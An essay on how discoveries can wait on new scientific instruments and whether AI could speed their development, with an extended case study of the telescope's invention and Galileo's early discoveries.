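# New scientific instruments, the discoveries that wait on them, and whether AI can build them faster

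## What it means for a discovery to wait on an instrument

Scientific instruments are devices and laboratory methods that let people observe, measure or copy things they otherwise could not. Some discoveries cannot happen until a particular instrument exists. However well they reasoned, nobody could have seen the rings of Saturn before the telescope or the shape of a virus before the electron microscope.

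Historians of science disagree about how much weight to give scientific instruments. Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) emphasises changes in concepts, and this is still the more familiar account. Jogalekar (2010), in *Microwaves, magnetism and machine grease*, defends the rival tradition, which emphasises tools, and considers Peter Galison's *Image and Logic* (1997), a history full of circuits and machines, its best statement. One of Jogalekar's main examples is X-ray crystallography, which locates the atoms in a crystal from the way the crystal scatters X-rays. Jogalekar argues that molecular biology would be unthinkable without it, but grants that science needs both ideas and tools. That is surely right, but it leaves open which of the two a given field lacks at a given moment.

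### What counts as an instrument

Reference works usually define a scientific instrument as a device or tool. LIMSWiki's *Scientific instrument* does so and adds that the meaning has changed with period, usage and law.

The definition of an instrument should include methods as well as devices, because a search for missing machines alone would overlook techniques like the polymerase chain reaction (PCR). In PCR, a chemist puts a little DNA in a tube with an enzyme and some other reagents, then repeatedly heats and cools the tube to make millions of copies of one chosen stretch. Its inventor, Kary Mullis, wrote that it took only "a test tube, a few simple reagents and a source of heat". Krauss (2026), in *Discovery tools*, puts the cost of developing it at less than a few hundred dollars. Yet it let people work with traces of DNA, from a drop of blood or a fossil, that had been too small to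 study.

Krauss defines methods as systematic techniques and tools as systematic instruments, then uses the two words interchangeably, as working researchers do. That broad usage is useful here, so "instrument" will mean a device or repeatable laboratory method that lets people observe, measure or copy something they otherwise could not. Krauss also counts modern statistics among the great tools, but that is too broad for separating what people can work out by thought alone from what they can't. A calculation counts as part of an instrument only when it works on the output of a measuring device.

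### The ten-year test

*The Rising Dominance of Methods Across Science* (Krauss, Rosenfeld and Bornmann, 2026) concludes that the availability of new methods sets the pace of progress. Its evidence is a count of papers that mainly contribute methods. This count shows that scientists spend a great deal of effort on methods, but it can't show that any particular discovery would have come sooner if a method had been available earlier.

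A gating instrument is one whose absence is the last thing preventing a group of discoveries. To find out whether an instrument was gating, we can ask whether the discoveries would have come ten years earlier if the instrument had arrived ten years earlier and nothing else in the world had changed.

Ernst Ruska had an electron microscope working by 1933, and the first pictures of a virus followed in 1939. Biologists had known since the 1890s that something smaller than bacteria caused certain diseases, because infected fluid stayed infectious after passing through filters that held bacteria back. They had samples to examine, but light microscopes cannot resolve most viruses because the wavelength of visible light limits the detail they can show. If the electron microscope had been working by 1923, the pictures would very probably have come in about 1929, so the discovery counts as having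 waited on the instrument.

The maser, the forerunner of the laser, does less well on this test. Charles Townes built it in 1954 without a specific application in mind, according to Krauss. If he had built it in 1944, some of its later uses would have come sooner, but others would still have waited for somebody to think of them. The test therefore gives a number of years rather than a yes or no. If having an instrument ten years earlier would have brought its discoveries forward by only three years, something else was missing as well.

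Whether a discovery waited on an instrument is always a judgement, because nobody can rerun history. The best evidence is that people had already stated the question and tried to answer it with worse tools. A short gap between the instrument's arrival and the first results is also evidence. That a discovery used an instrument is much weaker evidence, since a better tool can make a breakthrough possible without making it inevitable. The historical essay *Active-Passive Instruments* makes this point about precision in measurement.

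To test whether a field is waiting on an instrument that does not exist yet, one can ask its researchers what they would put in the instrument first, and what they would look for, if it arrived tomorrow. If the field is really waiting, they can answer at once.

### Other things a discovery can wait for

Some discoveries wait on an idea. In a randomized clinical trial, chance decides which patients get the treatment. Such a trial needs patients, a treatment and something like a coin. Physicians had all of these for centuries before the British trial of streptomycin against tuberculosis, published in 1948, which medical historians usually count as the first modern randomized trial. The economist Alex Tabarrok calls such cases "ideas behind their time". The Roots of Progress' *Why did it take so long* collects them and contrasts them with ideas ahead of their time, such as Charles Babbage's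 computer, which he conceived before the technology for it existed.

Sometimes the idea and the tools both exist, but hardly anyone thinks the question is worth asking. Pathologists had seen curved bacteria in stomach tissue since the nineteenth century. Most physicians believed that stress and acid caused ulcers and that the stomach was too acidic for bacteria to live in. Few people therefore looked further until Barry Marshall and Robin Warren did in the early 1980s, and a better microscope ten years earlier would have changed very little.

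A lack of money or permission can also delay an instrument. The Roots of Progress' *When should we be surprised that an invention took “so long”?* divides the obstacles to any invention into technical ones and the lack of a market. For a scientific instrument, the market is often one government. In 1993 the US Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator already under construction in Texas. Physicists found the Higgs boson, one of the particles it might have revealed, in 2012 at another accelerator in Europe. This discovery arguably waited on an instrument, but the instrument needed money, and a faster way of designing accelerators would have done little to help.

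### The missing part, and the earliest date

When an instrument is missing for technical reasons, often only one part, the limiting component, is not yet good enough. The airplane is an example from outside science. According to the Marginal Revolution blog post *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026), it had to wait for an engine with enough power for its weight, and such engines appeared around 1880. The post therefore puts the earliest feasible date for powered flight in the late 1880s. Similarly, an instrument's earliest feasible date is the first year in which every part it needs was available at the required quality.

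The Wright brothers flew in 1903, which the post counts as only just behind. A delay of about fifteen years is short in the history of technology, but it is half a career for a scientist waiting on an instrument.

It is easy to set an earliest feasible date too early, because the date depends on whichever part became good enough last, and that part can be overlooked. Jason Crawford, who writes The Roots of Progress, warns that anyone who claims an invention could have come much sooner must examine every part, material and manufacturing process and rule each out as the cause of the delay. Reliability and cost also matter. It can be hard to tell whether a part or an idea was missing. The Wrights spent years on wings and steering, and that work could be seen as supplying either.

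The writer Brian Potter used the AI model Claude to estimate such dates. In the results that (Roughly) Daily quotes, 107 of 166 inventions (64 percent) had an "earliest plausible" date within 50 years of the actual one. For the "earliest straightforward" date, the count rose to 150 (90 percent). So most inventions seem to follow their parts fairly closely, if a gap of 50 years counts as close. The difference between the two results shows how much the answer depends on the definition of feasible.

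### Four stages, and the steps that nobody can skip

Once the parts exist, turning them into an instrument that others use still takes four stages: design (deciding what to build), fabrication (making it), calibration (showing that its readings are right) and adoption (getting others to use it).

A mercury thermometer goes through all of these stages. The design joins a bulb to a very narrow tube, so that when the mercury expands slightly, it rises far up the tube. Fabrication means blowing the bulb, drawing a tube of even inner width, filling it with mercury and sealing it.

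A thermometer is hard to calibrate. The maker marks where the mercury stands in melting ice and in boiling water, then divides the distance into equal degrees. But equal degrees are right only if mercury expands evenly, and checking that requires a thermometer that is already calibrated. The boiling point mark also depends on altitude, because water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain than at sea level. *Instruments in Scientific Practice*, a chapter in a handbook on the philosophy of technology, describes even the thermometer's path to trustworthy readings as long and challenging, both intellectually and experimentally.

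Adoption took even longer. Daniel Fahrenheit was making good mercury thermometers in the 1710s, but hospitals began to take temperatures routinely only in the second half of the nineteenth century, after physicians had recorded enough patients' temperatures to know which readings meant illness. Fantner and Oates (2021), in *Instruments of change for academic tool development comment*, treat adoption as a separate problem. They write that scientists have always built instruments to answer particular questions, but that telling others how to replicate them is still "an evolving art".

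Many of the steps within these stages are serial, meaning that each must finish before the next can start. The thermometer maker can't fill the tube until it has been blown, or mark the scale until it has been filled. Ten more glassblowers would produce more thermometers by the end of the week, but the first wouldn't be ready any sooner. Some steps also have a minimum duration. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) points out that even in automated laboratories, cell lines need time to grow and chemical reactions need time to finish.

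Instruments also depend on one another in sequence. Asterisk's *The universal tech tree* describes a historical map of more than 1,550 technologies, which links each one to the earlier versions, prerequisites or components it came from. These links run in one direction and never form a loop. A team at the end of a long chain can't start in earnest until the people earlier in the chain have finished.

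Speeding up one stage of an instrument's development has a limited effect on the total time. Suppose an instrument takes one year to design and nine years for everything else. A computer that produced the design overnight would cut the total from ten years to about nine. It would save more only if the new design were also easier to build or check, which is possible but needs evidence in each case.

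### Why the question matters now

AI systems already do much of the reasoning and calculation in science, and fields that need nothing else get results quickly. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (DeBardeleben, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI, which posed about 4,000 open mathematical problems to an unreleased model and released 722 manuscripts in October 2026. A computer can both find and check many proofs, so the work does not have to wait for an instrument.

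In experimental science, a hypothesis still has to be tested. José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London spent most of a decade working out how certain drug-resistant bacteria spread their resistance. Google DeepMind reports that its Co-Scientist system, given the problem, ranked the team's unpublished hypothesis first among five within two days, and that having that hypothesis at the start would have saved the team years. It might well have, but the team would still have had to do the experiments that showed it was true.

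DeBardeleben asks what would hold science back if machines outdid people at nearly every scientific task that can be done on a computer, and names four limits: choosing questions, physical access to the world, validating claims, and institutions' decisions about what to do. DeBardeleben partly accepts that such machines would also choose questions and validate claims better, but argues that no amount of inference can supply a measurement that nobody has made. In an imagined search for a new material, AI agents propose ten thousand compositions, simulations cut them to forty, the program picks six to synthesize, and the instrument schedule has room for two.

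There are early signs of this in practice. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed more than 600 scientists, who said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, reports that about 44 percent said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages such as physical experiments and data collection, and 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. Hall adds that the respondents came from online panels, which may have drawn too many frequent AI users. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied academic scientists' messages to ChatGPT and found that reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's scientific messages. They warn that gains in some research tasks may do little for overall progress if other essential tasks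 remain bottlenecks.

The surveys show a shortage of experiments, but not how much of it comes from instruments that nobody has built yet. A laboratory with a backlog may simply need more hours on a machine that is already on sale, in which case it is waiting for the money to buy a second one. If the instrument doesn't exist yet, developing it would take years.

If missing instruments do delay many discoveries, AI may contribute most to science by helping to build them, as *Why AI systems are most useful as designers of new scientific tools* (Nature, 2026) suggests. King is very optimistic about automating science, but in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) still rates people above machines in physical grounding and in tacit knowledge of experiments, meaning skills that people have not written down and sometimes cannot. Building an instrument takes a good deal of both, which is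 a reason for caution. Forecasts that AI will fit a century of progress into a decade depend on how much of this work it can take over.

### What a person judging an instrument has to find out

1. How often do discoveries wait on an instrument at all?
2. Are the parts good enough yet?
3. If they are, how long have they been ready, and was it the idea that was missing?
4. If they are not, which component is the limiting one?
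5. How quickly can a small team finish when little stands in its way?
6. What can stretch the work from a few years to a few decades?
7. How will the builders show that the readings are right, and can a second laboratory copy the instrument?
8. Will discoveries follow at once, or could the instrument exist for years before anyone makes them?
9. Could calculation get the same result out of hardware that already exists?
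10. How much of the design can AI do?
11. How much of the building and running can it do?
12. Given the steps that have to follow one another, how long will the whole thing take?

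## How much of science waits on instruments

Alexander Krauss, of the London School of Economics and the Spanish National Research Council, has tried to measure how much science as a whole depends on its tools. Krauss's list of 761 major discoveries includes all 533 that won a Nobel Prize in the sciences or economics between 1901 and 2022. The other 228 come from seven books that each list the hundred greatest scientists in history and their discoveries.

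### What Krauss counted

In *Redefining the scientific method*, Krauss (2024) recorded whether the main publication behind each discovery used observation, experiment and hypothesis testing. Of these publications, 94 percent used observation, 81 percent used hypothesis testing and 75 percent used experiment. Only 71 percent used all three, which is what many textbooks call the scientific method. Among the Nobel-winning discoveries, about half of those in astronomy and in economics lacked at least one of the three, compared with a quarter in physics.

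In every case, Krauss did find a "sophisticated" method or instrument, meaning one that extends people's senses or powers of thought. Centrifuges, X-ray diffraction and spectrometers (which sort light or other radiation by wavelength) each had a part in at least 10 percent of the discoveries. Krauss concludes that such tools are "a necessary condition for discovery in contemporary science".

That conclusion follows partly from the definition, which includes mathematics because it extends the powers of thought. Roger Penrose's 1965 proof that black holes can form counts as using a sophisticated method, although he made no observations. So does John Nash's work on equilibrium in games. Krauss (2024), in *How nobel-prize breakthroughs in economics emerge and the field's influential empirical methods*, also counts game theory as a method, alongside econometrics and randomized trials. Statistical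 methods alone appear in 62 percent of the 761 discoveries. It is hard to think of a modern discovery that would fail such a broad test.

If an instrument has to be a device or a repeatable laboratory method, the 6 percent of discoveries made without observation or experiment did not use one, so the share that did is at most 94 percent. It is probably lower, because some of the older observations on the list needed little more than good eyesight and patience.

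Another approach is to count the prizes that went to instruments themselves. Krauss classes 149 of the 533 Nobel-winning discoveries, or 28 percent, as new methods or tools. Schindler, in *Two Types of Natural Kind Discovery*, looked only at the physics prizes from 1972 to 2024. The 53 prizes came with 71 citations because some honoured two separate achievements. Schindler assigns 27 of the citations (38 percent) to instruments and techniques, 33 to the discovery of new things or properties in nature, and nearly all the rest to general theory. These counts show that prize committees value instruments highly, but not how many of the other discoveries had to wait for a new instrument.

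Krauss and colleagues found that the share of papers whose main contribution is a method rose from about 20 percent in 1980 to 40 percent in 2019. The growth sped up around 1990, and they attribute it largely to cheap computers and the spread of data-heavy research. Many of these methods are therefore probably ways of handling data that scientists already had.

### The older argument about ideas and tools

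Historians and physicists were arguing about how much science depends on instruments long before anyone counted. In a talk quoted in Rickard's *Tool-driven Scientific Revolutions*, the physicist Freeman Dyson held that new tools start scientific revolutions more often than new concepts do. He complained that Kuhn had taken a single case, the quantum mechanics of the 1920s, as the model for all revolutions. In *Imagined Worlds* (1997), Dyson wrote that a new concept explains old things in a new way, while a new tool turns up new things that need explaining. He counted seven conceptual revolutions since Copernicus and about twenty that came from tools.

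The historian Derek de Solla Price had made a similar case in the early 1980s. He argued that new fields usually begin with a new laboratory technique, which its makers often develop as a craft, with no theory to test. Theory comes later, to explain what the technique has shown.

Dyson was a little unfair to Kuhn, who did write about discoveries made with apparatus. Schindler recounts that Kuhn discussed Wilhelm Röntgen's discovery of X-rays in 1895 and thought it had changed how physicists used their equipment, even though it overturned no major theory. Kuhn also distinguished discoveries that a theory had predicted from those that surprised everyone. This distinction is more useful than counting revolutions for judging whether a field is waiting on an instrument, because people can only know they are waiting for a discovery if it has been predicted.

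People who stress the importance of tools in science can also overstate it. Jogalekar repeats Galison's argument that even Einstein's theory of relativity owed much to machines. Einstein worked at the patent office in Bern, a centre of clockmaking, and would have wondered how the clocks at different railway stations kept the same time. That may well have helped him think about simultaneity. But he didn't use the station clocks to measure anything, and better clocks would not have led to the theory ten years earlier.

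### Needed, but not necessarily missing

Nearly every modern discovery relies on some instrument, just as nearly every one relies on electricity and written records, but that doesn't mean the instrument was the last thing missing. Marshall and Warren won a Nobel Prize in 2005 for their work on stomach ulcers, so their discovery is among Krauss's 533. They needed a microscope, but the lack of one had not held up the discovery. A count of the tools that discoverers used can't distinguish their work from the first pictures of a virus, which were impossible before the electron microscope.

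A list of successes also can't show how often new instruments lead to discoveries, because it leaves out the instruments that failed. To find that out, someone would have to list all the instruments and follow each one forward. In the 1960s the physicist Joseph Weber built large aluminium bars designed to vibrate when a gravitational wave, a ripple in space and time, passed through them. Other groups built bars too, but none of the bars made a detection that physicists generally accepted, so they would not appear in a list of great discoveries. Krauss concedes that "we only see methods that make it into publications", and says that many early methods are probably too limited to survive.

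The same bias affects another of Krauss's results. *Debunking revolutionary paradigm shifts* reports that scientists have abandoned only 1 percent of more than 750 major discoveries, and credits methods and instruments with much of this continuity. But a book of the greatest discoveries in history is unlikely to include ones that turned out to be wrong.

Krauss partly answers the objection about necessity by looking at how the ten most productive tools came about. Krauss found that their inventors had usually run into the limits of an older tool. Arne Tiselius developed electrophoresis, which separates molecules by pulling them through a fluid with an electric field, because biochemists were struggling to separate proteins even with the ultracentrifuge. Ruska wanted to see finer detail than light microscopes could show. In such cases people already knew what they could not see or separate.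 This is evidence that discoveries were waiting on instruments, but it covers only ten tools, which Krauss picked because so many discoveries followed them.

Unexpected discoveries offer another kind of evidence, because nobody needed to have the idea beforehand. A new instrument may have been all that was missing. Krauss's *Predictable serendipity* (2026) finds that about one in six major discoveries involved a reported moment of luck, and argues that the luck usually came from using a powerful new tool for the first time. For example, an improved microscope revealed cells, and a new spectrograph revealed the first planet known to orbit another sunlike star.

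The paper also credits the discovery of X-rays to the discharge tube, a glass tube in which a current passes through thin gas. This example fits less well, because the discovery needed both the tube and someone who noticed the rays. Physicists had been experimenting with such tubes for decades by the time Röntgen discovered X-rays in 1895. In Philadelphia in 1890, Arthur Goodspeed even made an X-ray photograph by accident, but he did not realise what it was until Röntgen announced the discovery.

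Accounts differ on how long discoveries usually take to follow their tools. *Predictable serendipity* puts the lucky ones "shortly after" the tool, while Krauss describes science up to now as having "large time lags between new methods and discoveries". Both could be true if the first surprises come quickly and the rest take decades. X-ray diffraction was discovered in 1912, and the structure of DNA, which depended on it, in 1953. An average lag would be hard to interpret, because a tool that stays in use for a century will keep leading to discoveries long after its invention.

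Schindler measured the delays between prediction, observation and explanation. Of the 33 discoveries of new things or properties, theorists had predicted 14, and the median time from prediction to observation was 38 years. The other 19 were surprises, and the median time from observation to a correct explanation was one year. In six of those cases the explanation came in the same year. So in physics, at least, it has usually taken much longer to observe what theorists predicted than to explain a surprising observation.

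This is the best reply to the objection, because it compares the two kinds of delay instead of showing that instruments are always present. It still needs some discounting. Schindler points out that the Nobel committee may prefer predictions that were especially hard to confirm. The averages, 27 years and 13, are also closer together than the medians, because a few explanations took very long. Superconductivity, the complete loss of electrical resistance in some cold materials, went unexplained for 46 years. The gap between prediction and observation can also include years of waiting for money, or years in which nobody tried. Theory probably runs further ahead of measurement in physics than in any other science, so the 38 years should not be applied to biology.

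The evidence therefore supports the view that discoveries often wait on instruments. It doesn't establish what the percentage is for science as a whole, though it certainly isn't Krauss's figure of 100 percent.

### Three signs of real waiting

For a particular field, its history matters more than general figures. One good sign that the lack of an instrument was holding up a discovery is that several groups make the discovery soon after the instrument appears. In 1976 biochemists published a way of pairing RNA with double-stranded DNA so that the matching stretches showed up under an electron microscope. Within about a year, one group at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory and another at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had used this kind of microscopy to find that genes can come in pieces. The DNA formed loops where it contained stretches that the finished RNA lacked. Hardly anyone had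 expected this, so a shared theory probably doesn't explain why both groups found it at about the same time.

Simultaneous discovery can also come from a shared idea. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace independently arrived at natural selection after reading Thomas Malthus on population, with no new instrument to prompt them. And when a discovery did wait on an instrument, only one group may make it, because some instruments are too expensive for a second group to build.

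Another sign is that discoveries stop when an instrument reaches the limit of what it can show, as they had by 1611 with Galileo's type of telescope. If ideas had been scarce instead, a few clever people should have kept finding more. The evidence is stronger if discoveries resume when a better version arrives. To judge a field today, one can ask whether researchers with the best existing instrument are still finding new kinds of thing or only more examples of the old ones.

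But a pause in discoveries does not always mean that an instrument has reached its limit. After Robert Bunsen and Gustav Kirchhoff began using the spectroscope to identify elements by the colours of light they give off when heated, chemists found four new ones between 1860 and 1863: caesium, rubidium, thallium and indium. They found no more on Earth until 1875, when the same kind of instrument revealed gallium in an ore that nobody had examined closely enough. Discoveries can also stop because researchers have moved to a more fashionable subject, or because there is nothing left to find.

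The remaining sign is that people asked the question long before they could answer it. Gravitational waves are a very clear case. Einstein predicted them in 1916. Weber's bar detectors failed to find them, and so did the first version of LIGO, a pair of detectors thousands of kilometres apart in the United States, which ran for most of the 2000s. Engineers then made the LIGO detectors sensitive enough to register a change in length of one ten-thousandth of the width of a proton. The improved detectors picked up a wave in September 2015, within days of reaching steady operation.

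This is the only one of the three signs that can point to an instrument nobody has built in any form. It will miss a great deal, because people can't ask about something they don't suspect. On Schindler's count, 19 of the 33 physics discoveries were surprises, and a survey of open questions would have given little warning of them.

A question can also stay open for years mainly because few people try to answer it. In 1948 Ralph Alpher and Robert Herman predicted that faint radiation left over from a hot early universe should still fill space. Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson found it in 1965 while trying to get rid of noise in a radio antenna. Neglect explains most of the 17-year delay, since few physicists took the theory seriously before 1965 and hardly anyone had looked for the radiation. To judge from a question's age whether it was waiting on an instrument, we also need to know who tried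 to answer it and what stopped them.

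## Were the parts good enough? The telescope

If a field really is waiting on an instrument, the next question is whether anyone could build it yet. That depends on whether the parts are good enough, not only on when people first made them. Craftsmen make a part for one job, and a new instrument may demand much more of it.

Galileo's kind of telescope needs only a weak convex lens (thicker in the middle than at the edge), a strong concave lens (thinner in the middle) and a tube. Italian craftsmen were making convex lenses for reading glasses by about 1286, and people were wearing concave ones for short sight in the fifteenth century. The earliest documented telescope dates from September 1608. In the 1940s the Italian optical researcher Vasco Ronchi asked why, in three hundred years, nobody had thought of combining two spectacle lenses. Going by the parts list, a telescope was first feasible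 around 1450, and there was no good reason for the delay of about 150 years.

### Testing the old lenses

Rolf Willach, an optical engineer, looked for the reason in the lenses. His results are in a chapter of *The origins of the telescope* (van Helden, Dupré and colleagues, 2010).

The first spectacle makers blew a glass ball, cut discs out of it and ground only the inner side, to make it flat. The outer side kept the curve of the ball, which was never quite round because hot glass sags. Such a lens could help an old man read, but it would have given a smeared image in a telescope. In the late fifteenth century, spectacle makers in Nuremberg began to grind the convex side in a hollow metal mould, which could give a much more accurate curve.

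A lens good enough for spectacles could still be useless in a telescope. A spectacle wearer looks through a patch of glass only about as wide as the pupil at any moment, so spectacle makers had no reason to care about the rim. A telescope's front lens, the objective, uses its whole surface to form the image, so every badly shaped part adds blur.

Willach tested 57 lenses from the early sixteenth to the mid-seventeenth century. He used each as an objective, with a modern lens as the eyepiece, and photographed an eye chart six metres away. The chart's two bottom lines were too small to read with the naked eye, so a real telescope had to make them legible. Five of the lenses were fairly good, four were mediocre and 48 were very bad. Even the fairly good ones failed this test at first. One, from a pair of spectacles that workmen found under the floor of a German convent, magnified the chart 3.3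 times but did not make the bottom lines readable.

Willach then covered the lens with a cardboard ring that left a hole 10 millimetres wide, and the whole chart became sharp. Only the central centimetre had an accurate curve, and the ring blocked the light that the rest of the lens was bending in the wrong direction. The other good lenses improved in the same way, but masking did little for the mediocre and bad ones.

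The convent lens dates from before 1530. Willach found no real progress in grinding between then and 1608, so the earliest feasible date for the telescope is about 1530. This cuts the unexplained delay from 150 years to about 80. The tests also suggest why casual experiments failed. Fewer than one lens in ten was good enough, so someone who masked a random lens would probably still have seen a blur.

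### The mask

In late September 1608 Hans Lipperhey, a spectacle maker from Middelburg, took a spyglass to The Hague, and on 2 October the Dutch government considered his request for a patent. Within about two weeks it had heard from a rival, Jacob Metius of Alkmaar, who had a similar device. The government refused Lipperhey the patent, partly because the spyglass was so easy to copy. Willach and van Helden, in *Long Route to the Invention of the Telescope*, describe the puzzle that no one had a telescope in the summer of 1608 and everyone had one a year later.

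Willach argues that Lipperhey masked the objective lens, reducing its opening from about 3 centimetres across to about 1. Lipperhey's rivals caught up within weeks. They could not have done so if he had invented a better way of grinding lenses, but anyone could see and copy a mask.

This is an inference, since no document describes Lipperhey doing it. Zik and Hon reject it in *Galileo's Knowledge of Optics and the Functioning of the Telescope*. They argue that almost any pair of spectacle lenses will magnify up to three times, even if the glass is poor, and that only Galileo's telescopes had masks until the end of 1610. Their evidence about the masks is a letter of December 1610, in which the Jesuit mathematician Christoph Clavius asked Galileo why he used such large lenses and then covered most of each one.

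Neither argument is very strong. Willach's eye chart shows that a blurred image can be three times larger without revealing anything new to the viewer. Clavius may have been puzzled by the size of the lenses and not by the masks, as the historian Albert Van Helden supposes. Giambaptista della Porta, a scholar in Naples, also sketched a spyglass, not made by Galileo, that reached him in August 1609. If the sketch is roughly to scale, the opening was about a centimetre wide. The mask therefore remains the best explanation, though the date of 1530 is based on what the lenses can do and doesn't depend on that explanation.

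If Willach is right, the last thing missing after 1530 was the idea of covering up most of a small lens to improve it. That must have seemed strange to the experts of the time, who believed that a powerful device needed a large mirror or lens. William Bourne, an English writer on practical mathematics, proposed a lens about a foot wide around 1580. In Bologna, Giovanni Antonio Magini was making mirrors up to perhaps a metre across, although a mirror has to be several times as accurate as a lens to give a clear image.

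### How two lenses magnify

Suppose a distant object spans a small angle *a* (in radians) as seen with the naked eye. A convex objective of focal length *F* would by itself form an image of the object at a distance *F* behind the lens, and the height of that image would be *F* × *a*. In Galileo's design a concave eyepiece of focal length *f* catches the light before it gets there, at a distance *f* short of the image. It straightens the rays so that the eye can focus them, and the object now seems to span an angle of *F* × *a* / *f*. The magnification is the new angle divided by the old one:

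M = F / f

The two lenses stand *F* − *f* apart, which is also roughly the length of the tube.

Della Porta's spyglass was about 36 centimetres long. Van Helden assumes that it magnified four times, which means the focal length of the objective was four times that of the eyepiece. The length of the spyglass was the difference between the two focal lengths, so the eyepiece's was 12 centimetres and the objective's was 48. That objective was close to the weakest reading glass a spectacle maker would ordinarily have stocked. Della Porta had written about combining such lenses twenty years earlier, but he called the device a hoax.

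According to the formula, a telescope magnifies more if its front lens has a longer focal length or its eyepiece has a shorter one. Galileo soon needed lenses of both kinds that he could not buy in a shop.

### From threefold to twentyfold

Galileo was then a professor of mathematics at Padua with a workshop in his house. In his short book *Sidereus Nuncius* (Galilei, 1610), he described three instruments. The first made things look three times closer. The second made them look more than sixty times larger in area, or about eight times in width. The third, he wrote, made them look more than thirty times closer, but he told readers that twenty times was enough to see what he had seen.

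He also explained how to check the magnification. The observer draws two circles, one twenty times as wide as the other, and fixes them to a wall. He looks at the small one through the telescope with one eye and at the large one directly with the other. If they look the same size, the telescope magnifies twenty times.

By late July or August 1609, Galileo had a telescope that magnified eight or nine times. A Venetian official, Antonio Priuli, looked through it from the bell tower of St Mark's on 21 August and recorded its size. From that record, Zik and Hon calculate that the objective had a focal length of 66.3 centimetres and the eyepiece 7.3 centimetres. Such an objective was an ordinary weak spectacle lens, but the eyepiece was much stronger than any lens that people wore.

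Zik and Hon take this as a sign that Galileo had a theory of the telescope and kept it secret. On the usual account, he worked by trial and error, combining longer and longer objectives with a standard concave lens. But with a standard eyepiece of 20 centimetres focal length, a ninefold telescope would have needed an objective of 1.8 metres focal length and a tube 1.6 metres long, and Priuli's tube was only about 60 centimetres long. The calculation rules out trial and error with the objective alone, but Galileo could still have tried stronger eyepieces as well, noticed that they worked and continued from there.

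Making the glass was the slow part, so the question of theory hardly affects how long the work took. A twentyfold telescope needed an objective lens with a focal length of about a metre. Spectacle makers could not supply one of the right quality, so Galileo had to learn to grind lenses. Valleriani's *An organ pipe as a telescope* describes a shopping list that Galileo wrote on the back of a letter late in 1609. It included artillery balls for grinding concave lenses, iron bowls for grinding convex ones, Tripoli powder, Greek pitch and felt for grinding and polishing, and two tin organ pipes that could serve as tubes.

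He also started with discs of glass much wider than he needed, because it was easier to get an accurate centre on a large surface. Even so, by his own account, only a handful of the 60 or 100 objectives he made, over perhaps eight months, were good enough to show what he had discovered. But when Giuseppe Molesini and colleagues tested a broken objective of Galileo's that survives in Florence, they found it almost optically perfect for use with the eye.

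Galileo had a lens for a twentyfold telescope by November 1609 and a better one around the start of January. He had gone from threefold to ninefold magnification in days or weeks, using lenses that were mostly on sale already. Reaching twentyfold took about four more months because he first had to learn the lens makers' craft, including skills they rarely wrote down.

### Did Galileo copy it?

Galileo always said he had heard only a rumour of the Dutch invention and had worked out the construction by reasoning in a single night. He argued that one lens would not work, because a convex lens blurs distant things and a concave one shrinks them, so he tried the two together.

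Mario Biagioli doubts that Galileo had only a rumour to work from. On 21 July 1609 Paolo Sarpi, a Venetian theologian and close friend of Galileo's, wrote to a correspondent in Paris that a spyglass had arrived. He admired it but thought it worthless in war. Editors had printed the letter several times since 1833, but historians had overlooked it and believed that the first telescope reached the area about two weeks later. The Venetian Senate had asked Sarpi to examine an instrument that a foreigner was offering for 1,000 zecchini. Sarpi's biographer, who knew him well, wrote that Sarpi was not allowed to open it, but guessed how it worked and discussed his guess with Galileo.

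From these sources and the dates in Galileo's account book, Biagioli reconstructs the summer as follows:

- About 19 or 20 July, Galileo is in Venice, where he gets a full description from Sarpi or sees the telescope himself.
- About 21 July, he returns to Padua and works out the construction that night.
- About 22 July, he builds his first telescope.
- About 27 July, he takes a ninefold one to Venice.
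- On 24 August, he presents it to the Senate, which doubles his salary and gives him his post for life.

No document shows that Galileo saw the foreigner's telescope, but it would be odd if Sarpi had told him nothing about it. Even a description of the tube, the two lenses and the size of the opening would have left him very little to work out, so it is easy to believe he did it in a single night. This doesn't explain his telescope that magnified twenty times, as Biagioli agrees, because nobody else had one for him to copy.

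### What each discovery needed

The first telescopes were good enough to show something new in the sky. A newsletter printed in The Hague in October 1608 mentioned stars too faint for the naked eye. In August 1609 the English mathematician Thomas Harriot drew the Moon through a telescope that magnified six times, the first known drawing of its kind, according to the University of Oxford's *Sidereus Nuncius, 1610*. The other discoveries needed better telescopes, and the table lists what each required, based mainly on Van Helden's account.

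| Discovery | Date | What it needed |
|---|---|---|
| Mountains on the Moon | Autumn 1609 | About tenfold magnification for a first view, twentyfold for detail |
| Many more stars | Charted early in 1610 | More light than the eye alone collects |
| Four moons of Jupiter | January 1610 | About twentyfold magnification, a lens that kept the planet's glare under control, and a firm mount |
| Saturn's two "companions" (really its rings) | July 1610 | Good lenses, and Saturn clear of the Sun |
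| Phases of Venus | Late 1610 | About fifteenfold magnification, a sharp outline on a very bright planet, and Venus in the right part of its orbit |
| Sunspots | December 1610 and 1611 | A way to look at the Sun, such as observing at sunrise or projecting its image on paper |

The moons of Jupiter are the best evidence that lens quality was the limiting factor. In the first half of December 1609, Galileo observed the Moon with a twentyfold telescope. Jupiter was the brightest thing in the evening sky after the Moon, but he recorded nothing about it. On 7 January, with a better lens of the same power, he saw three little stars beside Jupiter, and within a week he had found a fourth and knew that they moved with the planet. Van Helden thinks the earlier lens was too poor to show them, and finds it hard to believe that Galileo had simply not pointed the telescope at Jupiter in December. According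 to a translator's note to *Sidereus Nuncius*, seeing the moons requires at least fifteenfold magnification, in a telescope specially adapted for the sky.

Some of the later delays came from the positions of the planets, and better lenses would not have shortened them. When Galileo finished his good lens, Mars and Saturn were too close to the Sun to observe, and Venus did not show its half-moon shape until December.

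### Answering the doubters

Galileo's book came off the press on 13 March 1610, eleven days after its last observation. Few people could check it. Wootton recounts in *Galileo's telescopes* that some of the scholars Galileo invited to look refused, including his friend the philosopher Cesare Cremonini, while others looked and saw nothing. Johannes Kepler, the imperial mathematician in Prague, supported Galileo without a decent telescope of his own.

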